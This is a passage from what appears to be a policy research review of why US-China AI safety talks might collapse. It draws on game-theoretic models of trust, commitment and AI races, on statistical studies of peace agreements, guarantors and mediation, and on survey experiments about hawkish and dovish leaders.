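Kydd and Walter's central result is that extremists are most likely to derail talks when the side they attack believes that the moderates on the other side are strong. Their later article, *The Strategies of Terrorism*, gives an example. After Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian election of 1996, Israelis saw him as popular and powerful enough to stop attacks, so when attacks continued, they concluded that he did not want to stop them. Kydd and Walter add that a sincere crackdown may not help, because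 the other side often cannot see it and judges by whether attacks occur.

The calculated loss of trust does not depend on why the incident happened, so a routine spying operation can reduce trust as much as deliberate sabotage. American officials who assume that whatever Chinese agencies do reflects the will of the whole state will lose the most trust in China after an intrusion. Beijing faces the same problem with Washington. Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan was much stronger evidence of the president's intentions if Beijing thought he could have stopped her than if it thought he had no power over the Speaker of the House.

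A government might therefore be tempted to say after an incident that it does not control its own agencies. But a leader without that control may also be unable to carry out an agreement, even if he wants to. Periods without incidents also earn him less trust. With the numbers above, such a period raises trust to 0.75 if Washington thinks Beijing is in control, but to only 0.65 if it does not.

Whether a loss of trust ends the talks depends on how much a side would lose if the other broke the deal. Suppose Washington gains 3 if Beijing keeps the deal and loses 3 if Beijing breaks it. Washington then needs trust of at least 0.5, so the talks end if trust falls to 0.33 but continue if it falls only to 0.56. If Washington would lose only 1 from a broken deal, trust of 0.25 is enough and the talks continue in both cases. Kydd and Walter therefore recommend making each side less vulnerable to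 betrayal as well as building trust. By this reasoning, an incident channel should survive shocks that would end a limit on training, because a government loses little if the other side fails to call but could lose a great deal if its rival secretly kept training.

### A shorter future

Even governments that trust each other's intentions completely may stop cooperating if they expect cooperation to end soon. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed in the 1950s (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In this model, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

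Suppose two governments agree to show restraint. Each receives 3 in any year when both keep the agreement and 1 when both cheat. A government that cheats while the other keeps the agreement receives 5. If they play only once, both cheat. If they play every year, and each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats, a cheater gains 2 in the year it cheats but loses 2 in every later year.

Those later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today, where *w* is the discount factor, or how much a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. If *w* is 0.9, next year's payoff counts for 90 percent of the same payoff this year. The losses match or exceed the immediate gain of 2 only if *w* is at least 0.5.

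The model can also include a chance each year that an outside shock ends cooperation, whatever the two sides have done. Future cooperation is then worth less because it may never come, so the effective discount factor is the original one multiplied by the chance that no shock happens. With a 20 percent chance of a shock, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and cooperation holds. Cooperation fails once the chance of a shock rises above about 44 percent. At 50 percent, for example, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

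In the 50 percent case, cooperation ends at once, before any shock happens. A military crisis that does not affect the talks at first could still end them later if it leads both governments to expect such crises often. Chinese analysts' suspicion that an American president's promise would not survive the next election has the same effect, because it shortens the period in which Beijing expects to benefit from its restraint.

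The example assumes that a shock ends cooperation forever. The result changes if a shock only suspends cooperation for one year. Even with a 50 percent chance of a shock each year, a cheater would then give up later benefits worth about 11.8 to gain 2. A reliable way to restart talks could therefore do more to sustain them than any attempt to prevent crises.

If both sides always resume talks after a crisis, a government that wants to cheat could provoke a crisis and use the interruption to get ahead. A rule of always resuming talks works only if each side can tell an interruption caused by outside events from one its rival arranged.

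### When power shifts too fast

The political scientist James Fearon set out the commitment problem in a 1995 article on why rational states fight wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traced the mechanism. One side is stronger now but will be weaker later. To keep it from using its strength, the other side has to promise it a large enough share of future benefits. But once the other side has grown stronger, it will want to take back what it promised. The side that is stronger now foresees this and uses its strength before losing it.

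Suppose two governments have benefits worth 10 to divide in each of two years. Government A is ahead this year. If it uses its advantage now, it can secure 7 a year, or 14 in total, but the conflict destroys some of the benefits and leaves Government B with only 2. Next year B will be strong enough to hold A to 2. Even if B offers A everything this year, A would get only 10 + 2 = 12, so it uses its advantage and takes 14. Both would have been better off with 15 for A and 5 for B. B could sincerely propose that division today, but nothing would force it to give A the promised 5 next year. If power shifted more slowly, so that A could still insist on 5 next year, A could count on 10 + 5 = 15 and the deal would hold.

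Better communication would not help in this example, because neither government is mistaken about the other. In an earlier article, Powell (2004) found the same structure in models of coups, secessionist wars and wars between states. In all of them, the parties cannot bind themselves to a future division, and what each could secure by force changes over time.

*War as a Commitment Problem* also covers bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. AI talks largely fit that description, because chips, computing power and permission to train larger models all help determine who will be stronger when the next round begins. A concession today can therefore weaken a government's position in every later negotiation.

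Fast progress in AI makes the problem worse because power can shift more between one meeting and the next, and neither side can be sure which of them will gain. A shock that reveals such a shift, like an unexpectedly capable Chinese model or the loss of a chip supplier, can then be enough to end talks.

A government can use an advantage early without going to war. If Washington expects China to catch up, it has reason to restrict chip sales while its lead lasts, even in the week of a friendly summit. The November 2026 rule fits this logic. Beijing could reason the same way about its minerals, because they would give it less leverage if other countries opened new mines.

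Versions of the argument that predict war are more open to dispute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon himself doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most valuable tasks) would let a state disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in real conditions and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, falling behind in AI would harm a nuclear state but not destroy it, and the state would have less reason to attack first. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could be enough to prompt an attack. Sarah Kreps disagrees about the speed of the race. She thinks the danger is greatest during a long period when neither side knows what the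 other has, and that a faster and more open race might shorten that period.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a possible intermediate outcome in which states slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They doubt it would be stable, because each state would need to see its rivals' projects clearly and be able to disrupt them.

Kydd and Walter suggest three remedies for shifting power. An agreement can limit the shift, the rising side can make a sacrifice to show good faith, or it can join an institution that would punish it for breaking its word. Limiting the shift looks most feasible for AI, perhaps through ceilings on training that keep the gap between the United States and China roughly stable. Joining an institution has worked for governments that wanted to enter the European Union and feared expulsion from it, but no institution has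 comparable power over either the United States or China.

### Models of AI races

Since 2016, researchers have built models specifically for AI. In the first, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing developers each choose once how much care to take, and more care slows them down. Competition leads them to skimp on safety and, more surprisingly, so does knowing too much about a rival's progress. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later modeled how uncertainty about rivals' abilities affects spending on safety. In both models, developers are most tempted to skimp on safety when they are close to level with their competitors.

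Whether states can escape the race depends on what the modeller assumes they want. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so all of them race. This measure leaves out the damage from an AI disaster, and that omission leads almost directly to the conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states that want above all to survive face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly find that incentives favour cooperation once leaders understand the dangers of racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks to a series of games and finds that these risks could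 create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate the point at which one situation becomes the other. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or to pause. Racing has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing has none. A catastrophe hurts both states, whichever one causes it.

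Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little uncertainty about the technology. The outcome then depends on how the cost of a catastrophe compares with the value of winning safely:

- If the cost is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses even if the other races.
- Between those figures, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

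Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the upper figure to about 2.2. If one state is well ahead, another outcome becomes possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

A loss of trust would matter most in the middle range. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the model's payoffs imply that a state should pause only if it sees at least a 48 percent chance that its rival will pause too. A fall in trust from 60 to 56 percent would leave the pause in place, but a fall to 33 percent would start a race. Roussel and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves, and they list the lack of repeated play as a limitation.

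Their preprint has other weaknesses. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win the race, so pausing resembles careful development more than a real moratorium. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence, though anyone can check the algebra.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. "Pacing" means advancing no faster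 than the threshold.

When the danger is low, pacing cannot last, and when it is high enough, all-out racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and the firms may get stuck racing even though both prefer pacing. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too, and even this small loss is enough to rule out restraint by one side alone.

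The threat that both firms will race forever if either breaks away can sustain pacing, much as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Patience makes pacing easier to sustain when the danger grows with the distance above the threshold. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that hides its progress for a time can build a lead before its rival responds. In the intermediate range, pacing fails if progress can stay hidden for longer than a certain time.

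A political shock could end pacing this way even if neither side became more hostile. If a crisis led one government to send home the other's experts or inspectors, each side would take longer to notice cheating, and both would know it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay, though between rival states this access could also expose secrets.

Their case for openness seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information about rivals increased the danger. The difference is when the information arrives. Developers who learn that a race is close before making a single, final choice have reason to cut corners, whereas firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to catch and punish cheating. AI talks are closer to the second situation as long as neither government expects one decisive breakthrough.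 If either comes to expect one, sharing information about capabilities may encourage it to sprint.

### What the models leave out

Neither Roussel and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh include a political shock from outside the race. A game that the states play only once has no later talks for a shock to interrupt. The only random event in Fudenberg and Koh's game is an AI disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, so the game also excludes a smaller accident that frightens both sides into cooperating, as Chernobyl did.

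A modeller could add to the game an outside crisis that has some chance, in each period, of forcing both sides to race. This should make pacing harder to sustain, by the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though how much harder would depend on whether pacing could resume afterwards. The design of the agreement would matter too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much the first side to leave would gain. Under an agreement that relies only on verification, either side can leave suddenly, but the other can respond at once, so whoever leaves first during a crisis gains little.

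Nearly all these models treat a state as a single rational player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy comes out of many smaller contests, including a four-year American election cycle that rewards short-term decisions. Kydd and Walter come closest to including domestic politics, since their moderates and extremists belong to the same side, but their extremists are an armed faction, unlike a trade ministry that resists AI talks. Models with two stable outcomes also cannot predict which one the players will reach. That may depend on history, habit and a leader's remarks at a summit, which the equations leave out.

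These mechanisms predict different patterns in the historical record. If talks end because trust is lost, the break should follow an incident and be worse when the other government seemed to be in control of what happened. If they end because governments expect less time to benefit from cooperating, cooperation should weaken as soon as officials begin to expect a crisis or a change of leader. If they end because of a commitment problem, governments should rush to use an advantage before it disappears, even when they believe each other's assurances. Telling these apart requires knowing what officials expected at the time, and most of that evidence is still secret for the talks between Washington and Beijing.

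## Statistical studies of what makes agreements last

Researchers can compare many agreements to see whether those with a particular feature, such as an outside guarantor, lasted longer than those without it. These comparisons can't show what officials expected when they kept or broke a promise. Almost all of this research concerns agreements to end wars, partly because it is usually clear when a war has started again. Nobody has a comparable list of AI agreements, so researchers can apply the findings to Washington and Beijing only by analogy.

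### Why simple comparisons mislead

Governments do not assign guarantors, monitors and mediators at random, so comparing agreements that have them with agreements that don't can mislead. Suppose that 20 percent of easy ceasefires and 60 percent of hard ones collapse without monitors, and that monitors halve both risks. If monitors go only to the hard cases, 30 percent of monitored ceasefires will collapse, against 20 percent of the others, and monitoring will look harmful. If monitors instead make no difference but go only to the easy cases, 20 percent of monitored ceasefires will collapse, against 60 percent of the others, and monitoring will look effective.

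Statisticians call this a selection effect. A researcher can reduce it by comparing cases of similar difficulty, but that requires measuring difficulty. Battle deaths and the length of a war are easy to measure, but how much two governments trusted each other before signing is much harder to measure and may matter more.

### How often violence disrupts a peace agreement

Most peace agreements never face a violent challenge. In *Where Spoiling Occurs*, Reiter (2016) examined 301 civil war agreements signed between 1990 and 2011 and found spoiling after 65 of them, or 22 percent. Because one peace process can produce several agreements, he also counted by process and found spoiling in 46 of 138, or a third.

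In *Who Spoils and Why*, Reiter divides this violence into "termination spoiling", which aims to end an agreement, and "modification spoiling", which aims to change its terms or how the parties carry them out. He found the two equally common. Termination spoiling comes mainly from weak groups outside the agreement. Modification spoiling is most likely after comprehensive agreements, in wars over control of the central government and in more open political systems, where the terms most affect who will hold power.

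In Nepal, Maoist rebels signed a peace agreement in November 2006, but withdrew some months later and threatened to return to war. They wanted the government to keep its promise to abolish the monarchy and to fill more parliamentary seats by proportional representation. The government changed the electoral system, the rebels returned, and they became the largest party at the election. In Guatemala and El Salvador, attacks by right-wing paramilitaries in the early 1990s had little effect on the peace. Reiter contrasts these cases with Angola, where one spoiler restarted the war. In *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*, Nascimento (2018) summarises Reiter's view that spoiling is a bargaining tool parties use when other means have failed.

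If the same is true of AI talks, a government that suspends a dialogue may be trying to improve its terms, and the other side would be wrong to treat the suspension as final. Reiter's 22 percent does not measure how likely that is. He counted violence and started from a list of signed agreements, so his data would leave out a leak, a new export rule, or an attack that stopped the parties from signing anything.

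*Sabotaging the Peace* examines attacks during negotiations, using a model of lost trust and a comparison of civil-war agreements. The parties carried out a smaller share of the agreements when extremists had attacked. In later, larger-scale work, Michael Findley and Joseph Young also found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes in civil wars, and that attacks after a lull in violence often precede a return to war (reported by American University, 2016). But extremists choose when to attack, and if they strike mainly when trust is already low, some of these agreements would have failed anyway.

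The stage of the peace process also seems to matter. Findley (2007), in *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils*, ran a computer simulation of factions moving through the stages and tested its predictions on all civil wars from 1945 to 1999. Both the motives for spoiling and its effects changed from one stage to the next, so an average across all stages can hide these differences.

Violence can also lead a government to negotiate. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, used monthly data on African civil wars and found that rebel groups that carried out more terror attacks were more likely to gain a place in negotiations and received more concessions. This need not contradict Findley and Young, who studied attacks by marginal groups, while Thomas studied groups with which the government might negotiate. Thomas also measured whether talks took place and what rebels gained from them,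 not whether a settlement lasted. Stronger rebels may both attack more and have more to bargain with, which could explain part of the pattern.

Export restrictions are closer to the pressure in Thomas's data than to an attack by outsiders, because the government that imposes them also takes part in the talks. They could either draw a rival into talks or drive it away. However, a rebel group that nobody will talk to has more to gain from forcing negotiations than a government that already has a dialogue.

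### Guarantees in civil wars

Political scientist Barbara Walter argues that civil wars are hard to settle because a settlement requires both sides to give up their armies. While they disarm, a surprise attack could destroy either side, and neither could punish the other for cheating. Her remedy for this commitment problem is for an outside power to promise to protect both sides until a new government and army exist.

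In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) tested the idea on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if the combatants negotiated it jointly, the opposition survived as a political force, and the peace lasted at least five years. A guarantee could be as weak as a public promise to intervene or as strong as 10,000 troops on the ground.

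| Civil wars, 1940–1990 | Lasting settlement | Victory by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations and an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Negotiations without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No negotiations | 0 | 24 |

The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, since a guarantor can do little for enemies who refuse to talk. When Walter looked at those 17 wars alone, guarantees were still the best predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.78 with a lasting settlement (1 would be a perfect match). A war's length and death rate predicted success among all 41 wars but not among these 17. She infers that long, deadly wars push enemies to negotiate but do not get them to a settlement. Fear of an AI disaster might likewise start talks but not be enough to complete them.

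The two settlements without a guarantor, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her explanation. Neither side in those wars had an organised army of its own, so neither could launch a surprise attack after the deal.

With so few cases, the results depend heavily on how Walter classifies two of them. In Chad in 1979, three African states were to send a neutral force to police an agreement, but it did not arrive on schedule and the war resumed. Walter treats Chad as a war without a guarantee, though it could also be called a guarantee that failed. She counts Lebanon in 1976 as a success, but many histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. If both were counted as failed guarantees, guarantees would no longer have a perfect record. They would have worked in five wars out of seven, still far more often than negotiations without them, which would have worked in two out of ten.

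Selection is the more serious worry, since outside powers may offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway. Walter therefore looked for agreements that collapsed after the parties had settled their political dispute but failed to get outside protection. In Uganda in 1985, the government and the rebels agreed to share power and create a joint army, then asked four countries for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, and the two sides never carried out the agreement. Cases like this suggest that the combatants thought a guarantee was essential. They do not explain why Britain agreed to police a settlement in Zimbabwe but not in Uganda, and Britain may have chosen based on how likely it thought each peace was to last. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, noted that nobody had yet systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

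Guarantors could do less when the agreement itself settled more of the issues between the two sides. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie gave the southern rebels little more than his word. But the agreement gave the south a regional government with its own tax revenue, and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The Lebanese agreement of 1976 did not address the political and religious disputes, and a large Arab force had to enforce it.

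Walter (2002), in *Committing to Peace*, reported that 62 percent of civil-war negotiations between 1940 and 1992 produced a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of those bargains. Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, found that three out of four comprehensive peace agreements kept the peace among those who signed them. The two studies measure different things. An agreement can stop its signatories from fighting even if they neglect half of its terms, and Quinn and Sharif leave out violence by groups that never signed. They also found that when signatories returned to war, fighting most often resumed within a year of signing in conflicts over control of the central government, but could resume after five years or more in other conflicts.

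An AI agreement could fail in the way Walter worried about, with two governments still meeting and avoiding any open breach while neither does what it promised. The agreement would look successful if judged by the number of meetings held.

### Ceasefires between states

Walter reports that states settled 55 percent of their wars with each other by negotiation from 1940 to 1990, while governments and rebels settled 20 percent of civil wars that way. After a ceasefire, each state keeps its army and its border, so a state whose opponent cheats may be no worse off than before the deal and can retaliate. Agreements between states are therefore a closer match for AI talks than the civil war settlements in Walter's own data.

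Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied why some of these ceasefires last and others fail. The Arab-Israeli ceasefire of 1948, for example, failed within three months, while the next one lasted for years. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace will break down at a given moment if it has survived until then. The method can include ceasefires that are still holding, even though their final length is unknown. She also accounted for how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been and how the two sides compared in strength.

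Fortna finds in *Peace Time* that strong agreements markedly reduced the risk of another war. Helpful provisions included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes. She suggests that these work by changing incentives, reducing uncertainty about the other side's intentions and controlling accidents. A demilitarised zone helps in all three ways, because an attacker has to cross empty ground, which takes time and gives warning, and patrols that never meet cannot start a fight by mistake.

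Strong agreements may last only because the states that sign them already want peace and would have kept it anyway. Fortna tested for this and found that states usually invest more in the hardest cases. In the example of the monitors, that kind of selection makes a useful measure look worse than it is, so her estimates may be too low. She could not fully rule out that they are too high, because none of her control variables measures private intentions.

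The truce between North and South Korea has held since 1953 despite continued hostility and no peace treaty. A demilitarised zone and an armistice commission may have helped, but large armies and an American alliance also did, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

The joint commission is probably the easiest of Fortna's provisions to adapt to AI. A government could take a complaint to it before retaliating, and it requires no access to the other side's models. If an American company found signs that a Chinese agent had entered its network, technical staff from both countries could examine the logs before either government announced a response. The nearest equivalent to a demilitarised zone would be a rule that delays the benefit of cheating, such as one requiring advance notice of very large training runs. That would require a way to detect unannounced runs.

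Fortna's evidence has two limits that more data would not remove. First, only a few dozen wars between states have occurred since 1945, and few of them involved two nuclear powers. Second, she measured whether fighting resumed, so peace would still count as having held if the United States and China let every AI commitment lapse without fighting.

### Mediation and outside pressure

Mediators have a worse record than guarantors. In the 17 negotiated wars Walter studied, a mediator's presence had almost no correlation with success. Four of the eight lasting settlements had no direct mediator, and mediators failed in 26 other attempts. She argues that mediators get credit for guarantees their governments supplied. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, won praise for the Zimbabwe settlement of 1979, but the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops.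 Her measure is crude, though, because it records only whether a mediator was present, not what the mediator did.

Kyle Beardsley found in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) that mediation in international crises makes agreement and short-term calm more likely, but the peace less durable in the long run. A mediator with money or influence can reward the parties for signing and punish them for refusing. When its attention moves elsewhere, the parties are left with terms that neither would have chosen, and one of them starts to want a better deal. Mediation can also end a confrontation before each side has learned what the other can do.

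Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that, in wars between states, ceasefires reached under pressure from third parties were more likely to fail than those the combatants reached without it. When the fighting has shown which side is stronger, the terms tend to reflect that. An imposed ceasefire can leave both sides believing they would have won.

Selection could account for part of this. Mediators tend to get the hard cases, which are more likely to relapse. But difficulty alone would make mediated peace worse from the start, whereas Beardsley found it better at first. Another form of selection fits his result more closely. Mediation may lead the most hostile pairs to sign agreements they would never have reached on their own, which then hold for a while before failing. In that case, mediation has not weakened any agreement that would have existed without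 it.

No third country has pushed the United States and China into AI talks, but other pressures could have a similar effect. A summit date or an expiring trade truce can lead leaders to announce something before their officials have agreed what it means. The September 2026 announcement of an incident channel left the details for later, so the hard bargaining may come after the pressure has passed. Beardsley's result suggests judging the channel by whether it still works after a year or two rather than by how friendly the summit was.

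### When leaders change

Chinese analysts doubt that an American president's promise would survive the next election. Research on alliances suggests that having a new leader matters less than whose support that leader depends on. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel examined when states break alliances early. The risk rose in non-democracies when a new leader drew support from different social groups than the old one, but such a change had no comparable effect in democracies.

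In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll found a similar pattern in UN General Assembly votes. New leaders with a new support base shifted their country's voting, more so in non-democracies. A likely reason is that democratic leaders need broad coalitions, which overlap from one government to the next, and that courts and legislatures slow them down.

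There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to AI commitments. They would make the United States the more reliable partner, which is the opposite of what the Chinese analysts expect. But alliances are usually formal treaties between friends, while the AI commitments so far are statements by leaders of rival states. Congress did not ratify them, and a new president could drop them without breaking any law, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear agreement. The institutions that made democracies reliable in the alliance data do little to make leaders keep promises of this kind.

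Leadership changes in China are rarer than US presidential elections, which test American commitments on a predictable four-year schedule, and outsiders may not see them coming. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so no handover has tested a Chinese commitment for more than a decade. A successor from the same part of the Communist Party might keep his promises, while one who came to power by defeating Xi's supporters might not. It is also hard to tell from the alliance research how much a change in a leader's supporters matters in such cases, because a coup or revolution that brings one about often changes the country's interests too, and either could break an alliance.

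Ratifying an agreement as a treaty would better protect an American promise, but it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which gives opponents a new chance to block it. An easier protection, which none of these studies tested, is to place the routine work with agencies and technical staff who stay when leaders leave office.

### Could anyone guarantee an AI agreement?

According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs an interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. Her guarantors were much stronger than the countries they protected, as Ethiopia was compared with Sudan. No state is that much stronger than the United States or China. The UN Security Council could not be a guarantor either, since both countries can veto its decisions.

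Economic punishment is slightly more plausible. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control steps in chip production that the United States and China both need, and together they could in principle cut off a government that broke an AI agreement. But all three rely on the United States for their security. They might penalise China but would be unlikely to penalise the United States, so China would have no reason to accept them as guarantors, which leaves no guarantor in Walter's sense.

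Whether an agreement needs an outside guarantor depends on what the parties give up. The civil-war combatants Walter studied needed protection because disarming left them helpless. An incident channel risks little, and a government that accepts a temporary limit on training keeps its nuclear weapons, engineers and data centres, and can resume training if the other side cheats. An agreement to destroy chips or close laboratories would come closer to disarmament, and its parties would face the danger that ruined many civil-war settlements. Walter also found that letting each side keep weapons the other could see reassured them more than disarmament did. The same reasoning supports AI limits that a government can quickly reverse if its rival breaks them, even though such limits restrain less.

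Without any power to compel, a third party could still do useful work:

- **Host.** It can offer a place to meet when a visit to the other capital would look like surrender. The host can also keep a meeting on the calendar, so that neither government has to ask for one after a crisis.
- **Carry messages.** It can pass on a question that one government will not accept directly from the other. It can also draft compromise wording that neither delegation wants to be seen proposing.
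- **Hold data.** Each side could deposit sealed records, such as incident logs or counts of chips, which the holder would open only under agreed conditions. Both would have to believe that the other's intelligence service could not get in first.
- **Certify.** It can confirm one specified fact, for example that a developer ran an agreed safety test, without revealing how the model works.

A third party can help with unanswered calls by hosting talks or carrying messages, neither of which requires much trust in it. Certification requires more trust, and the evidence on it from civil wars is discouraging. Walter concluded that unarmed observers without military backing do little for negotiations or for carrying out a settlement. Dwyer, however, notes that the literature counts verification, operational support and enforcement all as guarantees, which makes it hard to say how much verification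 achieves alone.

Certification should achieve more between nuclear powers than it did in civil wars. A rebel movement that had disarmed might know that the government was cheating but be unable to respond. Washington and Beijing each have ample means to respond to a breach, but may not know that one has happened, or may believe in one that has not. A certifier supplies that information, and the two governments can punish breaches themselves.

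The third party does not have to be strictly neutral. Britain's sympathy for white Rhodesians seems to have made them less afraid to sign the Zimbabwe settlement, and most of the guarantors Walter studied had ties to one side. An AI agreement might work better with two certifiers than with one, if one came from a country close to Washington and the other from a country close to Beijing. A finding would count only if both endorsed it. This would make false accusations harder, but it would also let either certifier protect a patron that cheated by refusing to endorse the finding.

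## Experiments, expert polls and simulation games

Researchers can't easily use records of past negotiations to separate the effect of a leader's reputation from the effect of the circumstances in which he chose to negotiate. A president who fears criticism at home may make an offer only when he expects the other side to accept, which makes his offers look more persuasive than they were. A survey experiment removes this selection effect because the researcher invents the leader and randomly assigns which kind of leader each respondent reads about. However, respondents are judging an imaginary crisis and face no consequences for judging it badly.

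### Selling a deal at home

Political scientists call leaders known for favouring force and competition hawks, and those known for favouring diplomacy doves. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because his anti-communist record protected him from the charge of weakness. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed than doves, in terms of public opinion at home, to start a reconciliation with a foreign enemy. The usual explanation is that a hawk who makes peace is acting against type, which reassures voters that the policy is sound, whereas a dove might have made the same offer whatever the risks.

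Research on what leaders have actually done is less consistent. Some studies find that hawks make peace, while others find that hawks and doves behave much as their labels suggest. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) use a formal model and a comparison of four arms control treaties to try to reconcile these findings. They argue that a dove can also get a treaty approved but has to make more concessions to do so.

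In their model, politicians want to spend less on the military but also want their country to have a large share of some international good, which depends on how its military effort compares with its rival's. If the country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and the rival devotes *n*, a politician's payoff is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *g* is higher for hawks. Suppose both countries spend 25 percent and a treaty would cut both to 15 percent. A rival that cheats stays at 25. With illustrative values of *g*, the payoffs are:

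| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawk (*g* = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

The dove prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, while the hawk prefers it only if the rival complies. Kreps and her co-authors assume that the president knows whether the rival will comply and that most senators do not. A senator who thinks the odds are even therefore learns nothing about the rival when a dove signs, but when a hawk signs, she can infer that he expects the rival to comply.

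A dovish president can make up for this by winning over a legislator who specialises in defence and has the same information as the president. If the specialist is hawkish enough, other senators will believe the endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it. The president usually offers more defence spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Barack Obama, for example, won approval for the New START treaty by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, whereas George W. Bush had no trouble winning approval for his own nuclear weapons treaty.

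Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II, his treaty with Moscow on strategic weapons. Then a series of crises worsened American views of the Soviet Union and, according to Kreps and colleagues, made the concessions the bargain required too large. A geopolitical shock can thus end an agreement that both negotiators still want by increasing the concessions one of them must make at home.

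The comparison covers only four treaties, and the two presidents who won Senate support easily were both Republicans. Democratic senators already tended to favour arms control, and Republican senators had a partisan reason to support their own president, so party loyalty could explain much of the difference. The model implies that an observer may be unable to tell a hawkish senator from a partisan one.

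### How the offer looks from abroad

A peace offer also has to persuade the other country, where a hawk's reputation may count against him. In April and May 2021, researchers tested this in two survey experiments, with 2,389 and 2,186 American adults. Respondents read about tension between the United States and Russia in the Arctic in 2027. A fictional Russian president, known for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions, announced that he was closing some of his bases there. Respondents then said whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same number or close some.

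In a scenario where the United States was the stronger side in the Arctic and Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to close American bases in return if the Russian leader was a hawk. Support was 16 points higher if he was a dove, and respondents were 31 points more likely to think he wanted peace.

The result changed when Russia was the stronger side. When it closed one of nine bases and stayed ahead, about 17 percent of respondents supported closing American bases in return for a hawk's gesture, and fewer than 20 percent in return for a dove's. Respondents still thought the dove more sincere, but they didn't want the United States to remain weaker. When Russia instead closed seven of the nine, average support rose to 44 percent and was again higher for a dove than for a hawk, by 6 points. A larger gesture did not significantly reduce the hawk's disadvantage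 in either study.

If Chinese opinion works the same way, a small American concession on AI that left the American lead intact would win little support in China, whoever was president. A concession large enough to remove that lead might win more, but would be much harder for a president to justify at home. The American public believes its country is ahead, so the reputation of China's leader should matter more in how it responds to a Chinese offer.

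These findings come from one public's reactions to a fictional Russian leader, so they apply to AI safety talks only by analogy. Respondents who most resembled political elites, in education and interest in politics for example, reacted much like everyone else. But officials have intelligence reports and years of experience with the actual leader, which could make his general reputation matter less to them. It could matter more if they had already made up their minds about him.

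### What a leader's commitment can buy

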